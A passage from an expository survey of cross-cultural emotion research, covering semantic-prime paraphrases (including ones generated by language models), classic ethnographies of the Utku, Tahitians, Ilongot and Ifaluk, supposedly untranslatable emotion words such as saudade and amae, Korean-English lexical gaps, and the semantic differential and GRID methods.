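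The same applies to "good" and "bad". The French table of primes lists *bien* and *mal*, but a French speaker calls a good meal *bon*. The French word has to match the English one in particular sentences, such as "I feel something good", but not in every use.

The most heated recent dispute is over "have parts", which some linguists say is missing from Warlpiri, another Australian language. Most emotion paraphrases could do without it. Evans himself thinks languages may share a "solid core" of primes, while other primes vary between languages. If "feel", "think", "want", "good" and "bad" are in the core, the method would still work for most emotion words even if some of the 65 primes aren't universal.

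I think the lack of a fixed procedure for writing paraphrases is a more serious problem.

Goddard and Ye say that there is no mechanical method for writing these paraphrases, and authors have often revised published ones. In the 1999 version of "happy", which Santos reproduces, the person thinks "some good things happened to me", which suits someone who has just had good news. In the 2014 version, the good things are happening now and the person can also do many things, which suits someone whose life is going well. NSM analysts paraphrase Danish *lykke*, "happiness", with a thought about good things that happened before. Danish and English therefore seem to differ when *lykke* is compared with the newer paraphrase of "happy", but the difference largely disappears when it is compared with the older one.

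Not all Polish analysts define *szczęśliwy* the way Wierzbicka does. The chapter *Co to znaczy "być szczęśliwym"?* ("What does it mean 'to be happy'?") defines a *szczęśliwy* person as someone who knows they are part of a whole that goes beyond them. The paraphrase of *sčast'e* contains nothing like this. However, the chapter draws on the word's etymology, which links it to *część*, "part", so the disagreement may come from the method. A fairer test would have several trained NSM analysts paraphrase the same words independently. Goddard and Ye reply that a paraphrase is a hypothesis, and that a clear hypothesis is worth having even if it is faulty. This is a good defence of the method, but it means small differences between two paraphrases deserve little weight.

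A paraphrase may not capture everything speakers know about an emotion. Wierzbicka (1992), in *Defining emotion concepts*, held that paraphrases give necessary and sufficient conditions for emotion concepts, though not for emotions themselves. This conflicts with Russell's view that emotion concepts are prototypes without sharp boundaries. No prime corresponds directly to arousal, so an analyst has to convey the difference between calm and excitement indirectly. Speakers also know that happy people smile and are good company, but the paraphrase of "happy" leaves this out. Wierzbicka could answer that this is knowledge about happy people and not part of the word's meaning, but then the paraphrase would describe only part of the emotion concept.

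Goddard and Ye require that a paraphrase make sense to native speakers when it replaces the word, and that it have the right implications. But speakers may accept a paraphrase that is only close to the word's meaning. A stricter test would be to show them the paraphrase without the word and ask which word it defines.

The template also seems to favour theories in which thoughts cause emotions. But Russell's core affect can change without any thought, and people sometimes wake up happy for no reason. The primes themselves do not require thoughts to come first, so an analyst could drop that assumption and keep the method. Goddard and Ye's paraphrase of "pain" starts with a bad feeling, and the thought "I don't want this" comes later. In Wierzbicka's paraphrase of "a moment of happiness", the person feels the way people can feel when they have certain thoughts, but need not be having those thoughts.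 Only the paraphrase of "He was happy" makes the thought an actual cause.

### Paraphrases written by language models

An expert may spend weeks or months on one paraphrase. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, tried to speed this up. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash write more than 440,000 candidate paraphrases of English words, scored them automatically, and kept about 44,000. They trained two small models, called DeepNSM, on most of those and tested the models on 149 other words of many kinds.

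Their score has two parts. The first rewards the use of primes:

legality = 10 × (primes − other content words) / total words

The second tests whether a paraphrase identifies its word. The researchers hid the word in an ambiguous passage and asked three other language models to guess it, with and without the paraphrase. The basic measure is the gain in log-probability:

gain = log p(word | passage, paraphrase) − log p(word | passage)

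They adjusted this gain to reward paraphrases in which every line helps and none depends on clues elsewhere in the passage. Adding the two parts and doubling the sum gives a maximum of 100.

The larger DeepNSM model scored 24.6, compared with 22.9 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 13.4 for ordinary dictionary definitions. In a blind human ranking, the larger DeepNSM model came first 33 percent of the time and GPT-4o 28 percent. These are modest results, and GPT-4o is now far behind the best models. Even the larger DeepNSM model used primes for only 64 percent of its words, and GPT-4o's paraphrase of "rough" fit "pointy" better.

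Dictionary definitions scored higher than DeepNSM on the second part, at 12.1 against 7.3. Baartmans and colleagues attribute this to poor use of primes and to definitions that repeat the word they define. But only 10 percent of the dictionary definitions repeated the word. Even if each of those had earned the maximum of 40 points, the rest would have averaged about 9, still above DeepNSM's 7.3. The scoring may favour short definitions, since removing a line from one can remove most of its content. If that doesn't explain the gap, the result suggests that keeping to primes makes definitions somewhat less precise, at least for models trained mostly on English.

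The paraphrases translated better than dictionary definitions. The researchers used Google Translate to translate both into five languages with little online text and back into English. For Kinyarwanda, a measure of word overlap with the original was 35 for dictionary definitions and 56 for the larger DeepNSM model's paraphrases. For Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan, the scores were 20 and 23. This supports the claim that primes are easy to translate, but more strongly for some languages than for others. A text can also return to English intact after a poor translation, so Kinyarwanda speakers would still need to check that the Kinyarwanda version has the same meaning.

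## Emotions described by ethnographers in small-scale societies

A paraphrase of an emotion word leaves out much of how people use it, such as who may say it about whom, on what occasions, and what happens afterwards. Ethnographers learn these things by living with the people who use the word. Psychologists still argue about four cases from ethnographers' fieldwork in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Anger among the Utku

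Jean Briggs went to the Canadian Arctic in the summer of 1963 to study shamans. The Utku, an Inuit group of twenty to thirty-five people near the mouth of the Back River, had become devout Anglicans decades earlier and had no shamans left. A family adopted Briggs as a daughter, and during her seventeen-month stay she instead studied how they handled their feelings. Her book *Never in Anger* (1970) describes what she saw.

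Utku adults stayed calm when many Americans would have shouted. RallyPoint's *How Inuit Parents Teach Kids to Control Their Anger* retells two such scenes. In the first, a person who had spilled the tea said "Too bad" and went to refill the pot. In the second, a fishing line that had taken days to braid broke on its first use, and someone quietly suggested sewing it together. Small children could scream and throw tantrums, but older children and adults were supposed to have *ihuma*, which Briggs translated as "mind", "reason" or "will". Yet Dixon notes in *What is anger?* that some Utku worried that a man who never lost his temper might kill if he once did.

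Briggs learned the purpose of this restraint when she failed to show it. American fishermen who had broken one of the camp's two canoes wanted to borrow the other. Her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, privately told her to refuse, and she passed the message on. In *Emotions Have Many Faces*, Briggs explains that Inuttiaq had only been voicing a wish and would never have refused a white visitor. The fishermen got the canoe anyway. They left the next day because they feared ice, but the Utku assumed they were angry and feared reprisals. The whole camp then ostracised Briggs, so subtly that she blamed her low mood on tiredness. She found out from two letters to missionaries in which camp members described her as unhappy, easily angered and unable to learn.

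Briggs concluded that the Utku differed from Americans in how they judged and classified emotions, as well as in their rules for showing them. They thought a happy person was safe and an angry one might kill, so they cared about what people felt as well as how they behaved. Where English has "love", they distinguished *nallik-*, a protective concern that includes pity, from *unga-*, the needy attachment of a small child. Their *ilira-* combined fear, respect and shame toward someone whose actions one cannot control. Briggs took such cases to show that there is no universal set of emotion concepts, but she gave up her early hope of finding an utterly different human nature.

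Later writers have made the case sound simpler than it is. In *How Emotions Are Made*, Barrett states that the Utku have no concept of anger. She acknowledges in an endnote, titled *Ukta concept for anger* on the book's website, that they have a word for it but that its meaning is unclear and might resemble English "anger" or be closer to "childish, dangerous behaviour". Dixon finds no single equivalent, but lists five words for hostility, among them *huaq*, "to scold", and *ningaq*, "to attack physically". Briggs put all five under the heading "Ill Temper and Jealousy". The heading was her own, so it does not show that the Utku thought of scolding and attacking as forms of one emotion.

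### Sadness in Tahiti

Robert Levy spent about two years in the Society Islands in the early 1960s, partly in a village he called Piri. He worked mainly through long, informal conversations with individuals. His student Paula Levin considered these the key to his success, in an article summarised by Peaceful Societies (2006). His book *Tahitians* (1973) is about the islanders' private experience as much as their public customs.

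According to Gizmodo's *Can You Feel Something If You Don't Have a Word for It*, Tahitians who lost someone felt the loss but described themselves as sick. In a passage quoted by the blog swissmiss (2017), Barrett adds that they felt troubled, tired or unenthusiastic, and that their word *pe'ape'a* covers all of these. She infers that they have no concept of sadness.

Levy concluded instead that sadness in Tahiti was "hypocognised", meaning that the culture had few words for the feeling and few ideas about it. He called anger, shame and fear "hypercognised" because Tahitians had elaborate ideas about them. Fox (2018), in *Expressions of Austronesian Thought and Emotions*, explains that Levy saw hypocognition and hypercognition as ways of controlling feelings. People who know anger in obsessive detail can notice it early and check it. Grief that people barely recognise is controlled "by not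 being known", in Levy's phrase. For example, a grieving widower who thinks he is ill may rest or look for a cure, and his neighbours have little reason to treat him as a mourner.

Levy assumes that loss first produces a feeling, which people then interpret, correctly or not, through their culture. If tiredness regularly follows a separation and ends when the missing person returns, the separation probably caused it, whatever the sufferer believes. But the feeling may be no more specific than an unpleasant state with low arousal, which Russell would call core affect. Levy's evidence that Tahitians react to loss is therefore stronger than his evidence that their reaction is sadness.

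### *Liget* among the Ilongot

Michelle and Renato Rosaldo lived for twenty-one months in the late 1960s with the Ilongot, about 3,500 hunters and gardeners in the mountains of northern Luzon in the Philippines. They returned in 1974. According to Michigan Public (2017), Renato at first took the Ilongot word *liget* to mean "energetic" or "productive". *Liget* was also the passion that drove Ilongot men to cut off people's heads. In the chapter *Headhunting* (1980), Michelle recalls that when the couple finally asked their friend Tukbaw why men did this, he answered only that it was their custom.

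*Liget* grew in two main situations. A young man felt it when his peers had taken heads and he had not, which made him envious and ashamed. Taking a head was supposed to make him their equal. Older men felt it when a relative died. In Renato Rosaldo's *Grief and a Headhunter's Rage*, an older man explains that he needs a place "to carry his anger", and that he hopes to throw away the anger of his bereavement by throwing away the victim's head.

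Michelle Rosaldo's *Knowledge and Passion*, also from 1980, pairs *liget* with *beya*, the knowledge that lets a mature man direct his passion. She concluded that thought always shapes feeling, so she distrusted English descriptions of what headhunters felt. She wrote that a "naïve psychologist" would describe a man who could not move in front of his victim as frozen with fear.

Renato had thought the older men's explanation too simple. In 1981 Michelle fell to her death during fieldwork, and he found that his grief was full of rage. He believed he now understood what the men had told him. His experience could equally suggest that bereaved people become enraged whether or not they have learned the concept of *liget*. Yang (2011), in *Death, Emotions, and Social Change among the Austronesian-Speaking Bunun of Taiwan*, describes another formerly headhunting people who still have to work out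 what to do with rage in grief. So such rage may be fairly widespread, even if few societies have dealt with it by headhunting.

Henrik Mikkelsen began fieldwork in 2009 in a village a day's walk from the Rosaldos', among people who now prefer the name Bugkalot. His article *Facehunting* (2017) confirms that *liget* is an unpredictable rage that people associate with young men and the bereaved, and that former headhunters remember losing it after a killing. But he thinks the Rosaldos wrongly presented headhunting as a custom that everyone accepted. Without being asked, men told him they had vomited, fainted or wept with pity. One remembered pitying a woman who screamed as his uncle killed her.

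Most of these memories were decades old, and many Bugkalot had since become Christians, so later regret may have influenced these accounts. Mikkelsen doubts that conversion explains all of it. He points out in *Cutting Cosmos* that the Rosaldos also relied heavily on memory, since headhunting had already declined before their main fieldwork.

### *Fago* and *song* on Ifaluk

In the late 1970s, Catherine Lutz lived on Ifaluk, a small atoll in Micronesia, where the most violent act she saw in a year was a shove on the shoulder. Her *Unnatural Emotions* (1988) examines three emotions in everyday life there, including *fago* and *song*.

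She translates *fago* as "compassion/love/sadness". People feel it for someone in need, such as a person who is ill or about to leave the island, and it moves them to give food and care. Life on the atoll is precarious, so anyone may come to need such help. Feeling *fago* is a mark of maturity. It is also associated with power, since the person who can provide for others ranks above those who need help. The word is closer in meaning to Inuit *nallik-* than to English "love", although the Inuit live far away and speak an unrelated language.

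The Ifaluk word *song* means "justifiable anger". Lutz (1990), in *Morality, Domination and Understandings of “Justifiable Anger” among the Ifaluk*, explains that islanders use it only for a reaction to a morally condemned act, such as a failure to share or loud, disruptive speech. They have other words for the irritability of the sick and for the feeling that builds up over repeated small annoyances. Someone who is *song* need not confront the offender, who will hear about it through gossip. The offender then usually becomes afraid of what the angry person may do and behaves better. The chiefs' *song* matters most, and people normally direct *song* at those of lower rank, but people of low rank can also use it to protest an affront.

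Lutz concluded that emotions are cultural through and through, and that people use emotion words to negotiate over conduct and rank more than to label private states. Even so, her translation of *song* contains the word "anger". Whether it belongs there depends on facts of several kinds:

| | If *song* is a kind of anger | If *song* is a different emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | the same wrongs anger people elsewhere, and the same details make the reaction stronger or weaker | it occurs only when a person believes that the community's rules condemn the act |
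| Grouping | islanders who sort stories without using emotion words put cases of *song* with cases of irritation | they put cases of *song* with other moral judgements |
| Urges | the person wants to confront or hurt the offender, even if they hold back | the person wants the offender to reform and has no hostile urge to hold back |
| Body | the reaction resembles islanders' irritation and other people's anger | the reaction resembles neither |

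The moral cause of *song* is weak evidence that it is a separate emotion, since English "indignation" also requires a moral cause and Ekman places it in the anger family. A better test would vary the details of the offence. Sell, Sznycer and colleagues (2017), in *The grammar of anger*, ran 23 experiments in six cultures and found that people reported more anger when someone harmed them for only a small benefit or had targeted them specifically. If *song* varied with the same details, that would be strong evidence that it is at least closely related to anger. If it depended only on whether an act broke a rule, Lutz's case for a distinct emotion would be much stronger.

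The fear that *song* provokes also suggests anger, because it implies that islanders think someone who feels *song* might do harm. But those who fear a chief's *song* may be thinking of a penalty rather than an attack. The rows on grouping and the body require a sorting task and physical measurements, so they can't be filled in from gossip and definitions. Lutz has therefore shown that the concept of *song* is narrower than that of "anger" and has a different social role, but whether the emotion episodes differ is still open.

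### From talk to feeling

Melford Spiro, who had worked on Ifaluk about thirty years before Lutz, was a leading critic of the idea that culture determines nearly everything about people. He objected that ethnographers were treating a culture's ideas about emotion as if they were the emotions themselves. In *Is the Western Conception of the Self "Peculiar"?*, Spiro (1993) makes the same objection to research on the self. Burmese Buddhists, for example, accept a doctrine that there is no enduring self, yet the villagers Spiro knew believed they had souls. Similarly, an islander could sincerely say that people feel *song* only at wrongdoing, yet have exactly the same feeling after losing a canoe race.

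The objection applies especially to Michelle Rosaldo. According to Strathern's review *Taking heads*, her method was to treat what people say and do as a text and translate it. She could reply that talk is part of the emotion. When a chief lets people know that he is *song*, he changes what he and the offender do next, much as Reddy's "emotives" change the people who utter them. She could add that psychologists who use questionnaires also depend on talk. These replies justify studying talk, but the gap Spiro describes remains, because a statement can influence a feeling and still misdescribe it.

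Leavitt (1991), in *The Shapes of Modernity*, questions the division between mind and body that both sides take for granted. Using the anthropology of emotions as his example, he traces the division to habits of thought found in Descartes and Leibniz, and looks to Spinoza for an alternative. For Spinoza, mind and body are one thing understood in two ways, so an emotion is both a change in the body and an idea of that change. On this view, an ethnographer who records only meanings and a physiologist who records only heart rates each describe half of *song*. This is a sensible reason to collect both kinds of evidence, though it does not predict what they will show.

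### One observer, few informants

Each of these accounts rests largely on one or two observers and the people who would talk to them. Briggs lived with a single family in a small camp. However, she did not prompt the letters that revealed her ostracism, and her account of *ilira-* draws on Hugh Brody's separate observations. She also worked with a second Inuit group, at Qipisa on Baffin Island. In the 1990s she heard young Inuit use *nallik-* to translate "in love", and two slightly older women told her that spouses could feel *unga-* for each other. A description of "the Inuit concept" of love therefore needs to include where and when it was recorded.

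Other visitors to Ifaluk support Lutz's account of the island as peaceful. Spiro and a colleague saw only minor misdeeds in six months there, and four later researchers saw no violence among adults over a combined six months of observation. These reports don't show that *song* kept the peace, and foreign rule may have helped to do so.

The four cases are also not fully independent, because three of the languages, Tahitian, Ilongot and the language of Ifaluk, belong to the Austronesian family. Fox finds that many speakers of Austronesian languages have elaborate ideas about shame, fear and anger, and locate feeling and thought together in the heart or belly. If Tahitians and Ilongots both have rich ideas about shame, they may have inherited them from common ancestors.

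The anthropologist Andrew Beatty worries instead that ethnographers give too little detail about particular events. Most offer definitions, recollections and summary examples, which leave out the history between the people involved and how the feeling changed from one moment to the next. Beatty considers *Never in Anger* still unsurpassed in this respect. The canoe story shows why the detail matters. In Dixon's summary, Briggs angrily confronts the fishermen, while her own later retelling mentions only the refusal. Perhaps the Utku punished her for anger, or for refusing a visitor, or for taking a decision away from Inuttiaq in front of strangers. A glossary entry for an Utku word would give readers no reason to ask which. But a story this full covers only one quarrel, and comparing dozens of societies requires researchers to ask similar questions in all of them.

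## Emotion words said to be untranslatable

Far more people have seen a list of "untranslatable" emotion words than have read an ethnography like *Never in Anger*. These lists usually explain each word in a line or two of English, which seems odd if the word has no translation. But "untranslatable" can mean any of three things:

- The other language has no single word with the same meaning.
- Even a phrase or a longer paraphrase cannot give the exact meaning.
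- People who grew up without the word cannot understand it.

### *Schadenfreude*, *toska* and *han*

The German word *Schadenfreude* means pleasure at someone else's misfortune. English speakers had surely felt this before the nineteenth century, but they had no common word for it, so they borrowed the German one. The short definition is close to exact, and most people who hear it can think of an example at once. *Schadenfreude* was therefore untranslatable only because English lacked a single word for it, and the borrowing has largely filled that gap.

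Russian *toska* is harder to define. In the notes to his translation of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Vladimir Nabokov wrote that no single English word covers all its shades. He described it as spiritual anguish at its worst, often without a cause, and in milder forms as a vague longing, missing a particular person, or boredom. A translator can choose "anguish", "yearning" or "boredom" to suit the sentence, but the reader won't know that Russian uses one word for all three. Wierzbicka has paraphrased *toska* as, roughly, wanting something good to happen without knowing what, and knowing that it cannot happen. This fits the vague longing but not missing a particular person. Even if *toska* has a single meaning, it may have no exact paraphrase, though Nabokov's description gives people who don't speak Russian a fair idea of it.

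People sometimes claim that only Koreans can understand *han*. Drawing on a 2017 article by Sandra Kim, Jung and colleagues define it either as unresolved resentment, grief and anger, or as a lasting emotion that includes the grief of historical memory. English has no single word for either. Resentment over a wrong that nobody put right is familiar everywhere. If *han* requires remembering Korea's history as one's own, few outsiders could feel it, but they could still understand it, much as someone with living parents can understand an orphan's grief. Kim traces the idea of *han* as a national trait to the period of Japanese colonial rule, so the idea may be much younger than it is reputed to be.

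### *Saudade*

English speakers usually translate Portuguese *saudade* as "longing" or "nostalgia". Bułat Silva (2012) reports in *Saudade* that the Portuguese believe no other language has an equivalent. She describes the word as covering feelings ranging from sadness to happiness, which "homesickness" does not. But other languages have related words, and Bułat Silva's *Time in Portuguese saudade and other words of longing* compares several that refer to pain caused by distance.

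Farrell (2006), in *Portuguese saudade and other emotions of absence and longing*, paraphrases *saudade* in semantic primes while stressing that it is specific to its culture. But an exact paraphrase may not be possible. Neto and Mullet (2014), in *A prototype analysis of the portuguese concept of saudade*, asked people in Portugal to list its features. Each person thought of about seven, but together they listed 182, and their ratings of how central each feature was varied considerably. No paraphrase of a few lines could include all of this. But English speakers would probably produce a long list for "love" too, so this result does not show that *saudade* is unusual.

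Outsiders can understand much of *saudade*. Neto, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) describe a questionnaire that measures it indirectly, with statements such as "I suffer from lack of affection" and "I keep remembering the past." An English speaker who has never heard the word can agree or disagree with these. However, the statements convey the pain of *saudade* better than the pleasure, and Neto and colleagues consider it a mixed emotion.

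### *Amae*

The word *amae* comes from the Japanese for "sweet". In *Day-to-Day Experiences of Amae in Japanese Romantic Relationships*, Marshall, Chuong and Aikawa use it for both the warmth of knowing that someone will indulge you and the behaviour that relies on this indulgence. For example, a ten-year-old Japanese boy who can dress himself shows *amae* when he asks his mother to dress him, confident that she will.

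The psychiatrist Takeo Doi made *amae* famous among Western psychologists with *The Anatomy of Dependence*, which appeared in English in 1973. According to Smith and Nomi (2005), Doi argued that European languages have no equivalent of the word, and that Western societies therefore do not recognise the need to depend on others and be loved. Marshall and colleagues add that Doi took the lack of an equivalent as a sign of a uniquely Japanese psychology. By 1996 he had moderated his claim, accepting that people everywhere know the feeling of closeness and holding that only the rich meaning of the word was distinctively Japanese.

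He was right that English has no equivalent. Translators have tried "whining", "sulking", "being spoiled" and the British slang word "mardy", but Marshall and colleagues point out that these all sound disapproving, while *amae* is usually positive.

A paraphrase conveys *amae* better than a single English word does. *Further Clarifications of the Concept of Amae* (Yamaguchi, 2004) defines it as presuming that someone will accept your inappropriate behaviour or request. A boy who asks for help because he has a broken arm would not count, since his request is appropriate. Yamaguchi tested the definition by giving Japanese participants 20 stories in which someone did something inappropriate. When the character presumed that the other person would accept the behaviour, 87 percent of participants called it *amae*, compared with 59 percent when the story did not mention any presumption and 42 percent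 when the character did not presume acceptance. The presumption matters, but many participants applied the word without it, so the definition is good but not exact.

The psychologist Kazuko Behrens found an even wider range of cases in interviews with 63 people, most of them mothers of preschool children in Japan. Science News' *Beg Your Indulgence* reports that these included friends who expect to borrow each other's class notes, which isn't really inappropriate. Behrens also counts a case with little sweetness in it, in which a boss at the bank where she worked demanded that she leave her work to serve tea to visitors.

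Marshall and colleagues cite research that found *amae* among people whose languages have no word for it. In one experiment, Americans and Japanese read stories in which a friend made an inappropriate request of them, made no request, or asked another friend instead. Both groups felt more positive and thought the friend felt closer to them when the friend asked them. The Americans therefore understood, without having the word, that an inappropriate request can be a sign of affection. Unlike the Japanese, however, they also felt more in control when the friend asked them than when the friend asked for nothing.

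This is good evidence that outsiders can understand requests between friends. It doesn't show whether Americans would group such requests with a boss's demand for tea, which may depend more on having the word. Outsiders can also misread *amae*. The psychologist Fred Rothbaum thinks many Western researchers have mistaken the clinging of Japanese children for insecure attachment, when it is an accepted way of getting close to their mothers.

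Smith and Nomi challenged Doi's contrast between the two societies in another way. They took Japanese and American ratings of how good, powerful and lively various words seemed, and used a computer program to predict how mothers and children would treat each other. They concluded that these roles were more alike in the two countries than scholars since Doi had supposed. Japanese raters even thought less of dependence, and more of independence, than Americans did. However, the study predicted behaviour from word ratings and did not observe mothers with their children. Yamaguchi also argues that *amae* is not dependence, because a child who practises it gets the parent to do what the child wants. If so, the low ratings for dependence are weak evidence about *amae*.

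In *Japanese emotion concepts*, Barrett gives *amae* as an example of a concept that is more about what people do than what they feel. A researcher who compared only the feelings of Japanese and American participants could therefore miss much of the difference.

### From a missing word to a missing emotion

The argument from lexical gaps to different emotions needs more than a missing word. Applied to *amae*, it runs as follows:

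1. Japanese has a word for *amae*, and English does not.
2. People whose language has no word for an emotion have no concept of it.
3. People who have no concept of an emotion do not have that emotion.
4. So English speakers do not have the emotion of *amae*.

Bilinguals can check the claim about the two languages, and here it holds. But lacking a word for an emotion does not always mean lacking the concept, as *Schadenfreude* shows. To show that people lack a particular concept, researchers would need evidence that people without the word do not group the relevant situations together. For example, they could describe three cases of *amae* to Americans and ask them to pick a fourth from a mixed set. Levy's claim that Tahitians "hypocognised" sadness had more support than vocabulary alone, because he had also interviewed people about their losses.

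Barrett could accept something like the step from concepts to emotions, while Ekman would reject it. So anyone who uses the argument to support constructionism without measuring feelings, bodily responses and behaviour in both countries assumes part of what they want to prove.

A common reply is that outsiders learn and borrow these words easily, so they must already have had the emotions. Ease of learning does suggest that they already had the concepts needed to understand the words. But Barrett could answer that a definition lets people combine those concepts into a new one, and that they begin to have the emotion only then. Borrowers may also change a word's meaning. German *Angst* can refer to fear of a physical danger, such as a charging dog, but English speakers would not call that fear "angst".

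Explanations seem to help when a single-word translation is inadequate. Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating the Untranslatable*, asked bilinguals to rank seven English versions of Spanish and Japanese sentences that were hard to translate. On average, the raters preferred versions with an added explanation, such as a note that *sobremesa* is time spent talking at the table after a meal. But the raters already knew the original language, so their preference does not prove that other readers would understand these versions.

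Having a word for an emotion may change how often people notice it, even if outsiders can understand the emotion too. Lynch (2025) reports in *Researcher examines the ties between language and emotion* that the psychologist Katie Hoemann thinks people can recognise feelings they have no words for, but that a word makes this much more efficient. Someone who says "I miss my old street, and I'm enjoying missing it" has to work out the combination for themselves, whereas a Portuguese speaker has heard other people call it *saudade* since childhood.

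An experiment on ordinary categories gives this idea some support. Rissman, Liu and Lupyan (2023), in *Gaps in the Lexicon Restrict Communication*, had Chinese and English speakers give clues to help a partner find three related words in a grid. Some categories had a name only in Chinese, such as *tiáowèipǐn*, roughly "ingredients for seasoning food", and others had a name only in English. Partners chose more accurately when their language had a name for the category, but only because the clue-givers used it. Having the name did not measurably change how similar people thought the category's members were. If emotion words work the same way, they may mainly affect what people discuss, and perhaps through that what they notice.

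Nobody has shown that having the word *saudade* makes people notice the feeling more often. In surveys, about 40 percent of Portuguese adolescents, students and migrants reported feeling it often or very often, but researchers can't ask the same question of people who don't know the word. They could give Portuguese and English speakers the indirect questionnaire, then ask both groups to keep diaries of when they noticed such feelings. If the two groups had similar questionnaire scores but the Portuguese speakers recorded more episodes, the word would be a plausible reason.

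### Tim Lomas's collection

The psychologist Tim Lomas published 216 "untranslatable" words for aspects of well-being in *Towards a Positive Cross-Cultural Lexicography* (2016), and later expanded the collection online. He sorted the words into feelings, relationships and character. He hoped that they would show how cultures differ in their ideas of well-being. He also hoped that English speakers would enrich their lives by learning the words, which is possible only if outsiders can understand them.

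The collection is useful for finding words to study, but it is weak evidence about emotions. Lomas found many of the words on websites that list such words, and a short English gloss cannot show how speakers use a word or how many of them know it. Two of his three groups are not primarily about feelings. He also looked for words about well-being that seemed to lack English equivalents, so the collection cannot show how common such gaps are, or whether they are more common for pleasant than for unpleasant states.

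It also treats English as the standard. "Untranslatable" nearly always means "untranslatable into English", although a Korean speaker could make a similar list of English words. Hoemann, who kept a database of untranslatable emotions for years, acknowledges this limitation. *Metaphorical Representation of the Ambivalent Emotion Concept Benteha* (Mizin and Slavova, 2026) avoids this limitation by comparing Ukrainian *benteha*, which ranges from anxiety to amorous excitement, with German *Angst* and *Sehnsucht* ("longing"). Writers described *benteha* as a burden in 29 percent of its metaphorical uses, compared with about 3 percent for each German word.

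They conclude that *benteha* is specific to Ukrainian culture. But the high figure comes largely from the phrase *nepozbuvna benteha*, "persistent anxiety", which a translator coined for the Ukrainian edition of John Fowles's English novel *The Magus*. Ukrainian readers found the phrase so obscure that they argued about it and turned it into an internet meme, which suggests that native speakers, too, sometimes need an emotion word explained.

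### Counting gaps between Korean and English

Jung and colleagues' EVOKE dataset is better for measuring how common lexical gaps are because it covers both directions, Korean to English and English to Korean. They collected emotion words from three earlier lists in each language. Two Korean–English bilinguals checked each word against two bilingual dictionaries and compared Korean and English dictionary definitions to confirm that the meanings matched. A word counted as a lexical gap if they found no single word in the other language with the same meaning.

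| | Korean words | No English equivalent | English words | No Korean equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 591 | 16 | 512 | 12 |
| Adjectives | 606 | 19 | 668 | 38 |
| Verbs | 230 | 16 | 219 | 5 |
| Total | 1,427 | 51 | 1,399 | 55 |

Only about 4 percent of the words in each language were gaps. These totals count a noun and a related verb separately, so one missing meaning could be counted more than once. The lists also include words such as "clueless" that many researchers would not call emotion words. Under a strict set of criteria, Jung and colleagues would keep only 425 Korean and 317 English adjectives. The proportion of gaps among those words could be higher or lower.

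Korean has no single word for the English "moody", but it has a phrase for someone whose moods change a lot. Jung and colleagues found neither a word nor a standard phrase in English for *taptaphada*, the discomfort felt when a person or situation gets in the way of what one expects. "Frustrated" comes fairly close, so the number of gaps depends partly on how exact a match the bilinguals required. Jung and colleagues suggest comparing embeddings across languages to look for the nearest neighbours of such words.

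The other 96 percent of words do not all match neatly. The bilinguals gave several equivalents for 38 percent of the Korean words and 34 percent of the English ones. *Uulhata* has six: "depressed", "dismal", "gloomy", "low", "down" and "blue". *Pukkŭrŏpta* can be translated as "shy" or "shameful", so it is not a gap either.

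## Emotion meanings as profiles of features

A dictionary translates the Korean word *pukkŭrŏpta* as both "shy" and "shameful", but doesn't show how close it is to either. Researchers can measure this by asking speakers of each language the same detailed questions about their own words and comparing the answers as numbers. The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed a general method of this kind in the 1950s. A later questionnaire, the GRID, uses a similar method specifically for emotion words.

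### The semantic differential

In Osgood's semantic differential, people rate a word on scales between opposite adjectives. Examples in lecture slides from the University of Waterloo include cold–hot, light–heavy and soothing–arousing. The same scales work for "mother", "war" and "anger", so any word can have a row of ratings.

Osgood then used factor analysis to find correlated scales. If words that score high on "nice" also tend to score high on "good", a single factor can replace both scales with little loss. Three factors replaced most of the scales: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or passive). They account for about half of the variation in people's ratings. According to the Waterloo slides, researchers have found them in at least 40 languages and cultures.

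Much of the early evidence comes from *Cross-cultural universals of affective meaning* (Osgood, May and Miron, 1975). The researchers built scales from adjectives that speakers in each community supplied, and analysed the languages both separately and together. Translation from English therefore can't easily explain why the same three factors kept appearing.

But three scores give little information about what a word refers to. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and agitated, so evaluation and activity hardly separate them. Potency might, because angry people usually feel more able to act than frightened people. But someone who thinks of fear as a force that takes people over could reasonably rate it as strong too. Even a clear difference in potency would not show that fear involves a danger and an urge to escape, while anger involves an offence and an urge to confront someone. Soriano (2013),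 in *Linguistic theories of lexical meaning*, distinguishes a word's connotations (the values people associate with it) from its denotation (the thing it names). Osgood's factors mostly describe connotations, while the GRID is for studying denotation.

### The GRID

The idea for the GRID came from a conversation between the psychologists Klaus Scherer and Nico Frijda, who suspected that different emotion words emphasise different parts of an emotion. "Irritation", for example, may be mostly about how a person judges an event, and "rage" more about the body, the face and the urge to act. Scherer's theory, the Component Process Model, already divided emotions into such parts. It treats an emotion as an episode in which several systems of the body and mind change together in response to an event that matters to the person's goals.

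Fontaine, Scherer and Soriano (2013), in *Components of Emotional Meaning*, describe the resulting questionnaire. It is a grid of 24 emotion terms, including words for joy, fear, shame and pride, and 142 features. The features belong to five components:

- appraisal, such as judging that an event has good consequences for oneself
- bodily reactions, such as a faster heartbeat
- expression, such as smiling
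- action tendencies, such as wanting to be near someone
- feeling, such as feeling good or in control

Native speakers rate how likely each feature is to be part of a word's meaning. Averaging their ratings gives each word a profile of 142 numbers. A word's embedding in a language model is also a list of numbers, but each number in a GRID profile stands for a known feature.

An earlier version had 144 features and a sixth component, the regulation of emotion. Fontaine, Scherer and colleagues (2007) used it in *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* to compare emotion words in English, French and Dutch. They found that representing the similarities and differences in meaning required two dimensions besides valence and arousal: power, which is how much control the person has, and novelty, which is how sudden or unexpected the event is. The 2013 project extended the work to 34 samples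 from 27 countries, covering 23 languages. The pooled data gave the same four dimensions in the same order of importance.

*Affective Robotics*, a study of 201 British and 124 Polish participants, shows how unequal the dimensions are. Together they explained about 82 percent of the variance in *Affective Robotics*, divided as follows:

| Dimension | Share of variance | Example of what it separates |
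|---|---|---|
| Valence | 52.9% | joy from sadness |
| Power | 15.5% | anger from fear |
| Arousal | 8.3% | anger from sadness |
| Novelty | 5.1% | surprise from most other emotions |

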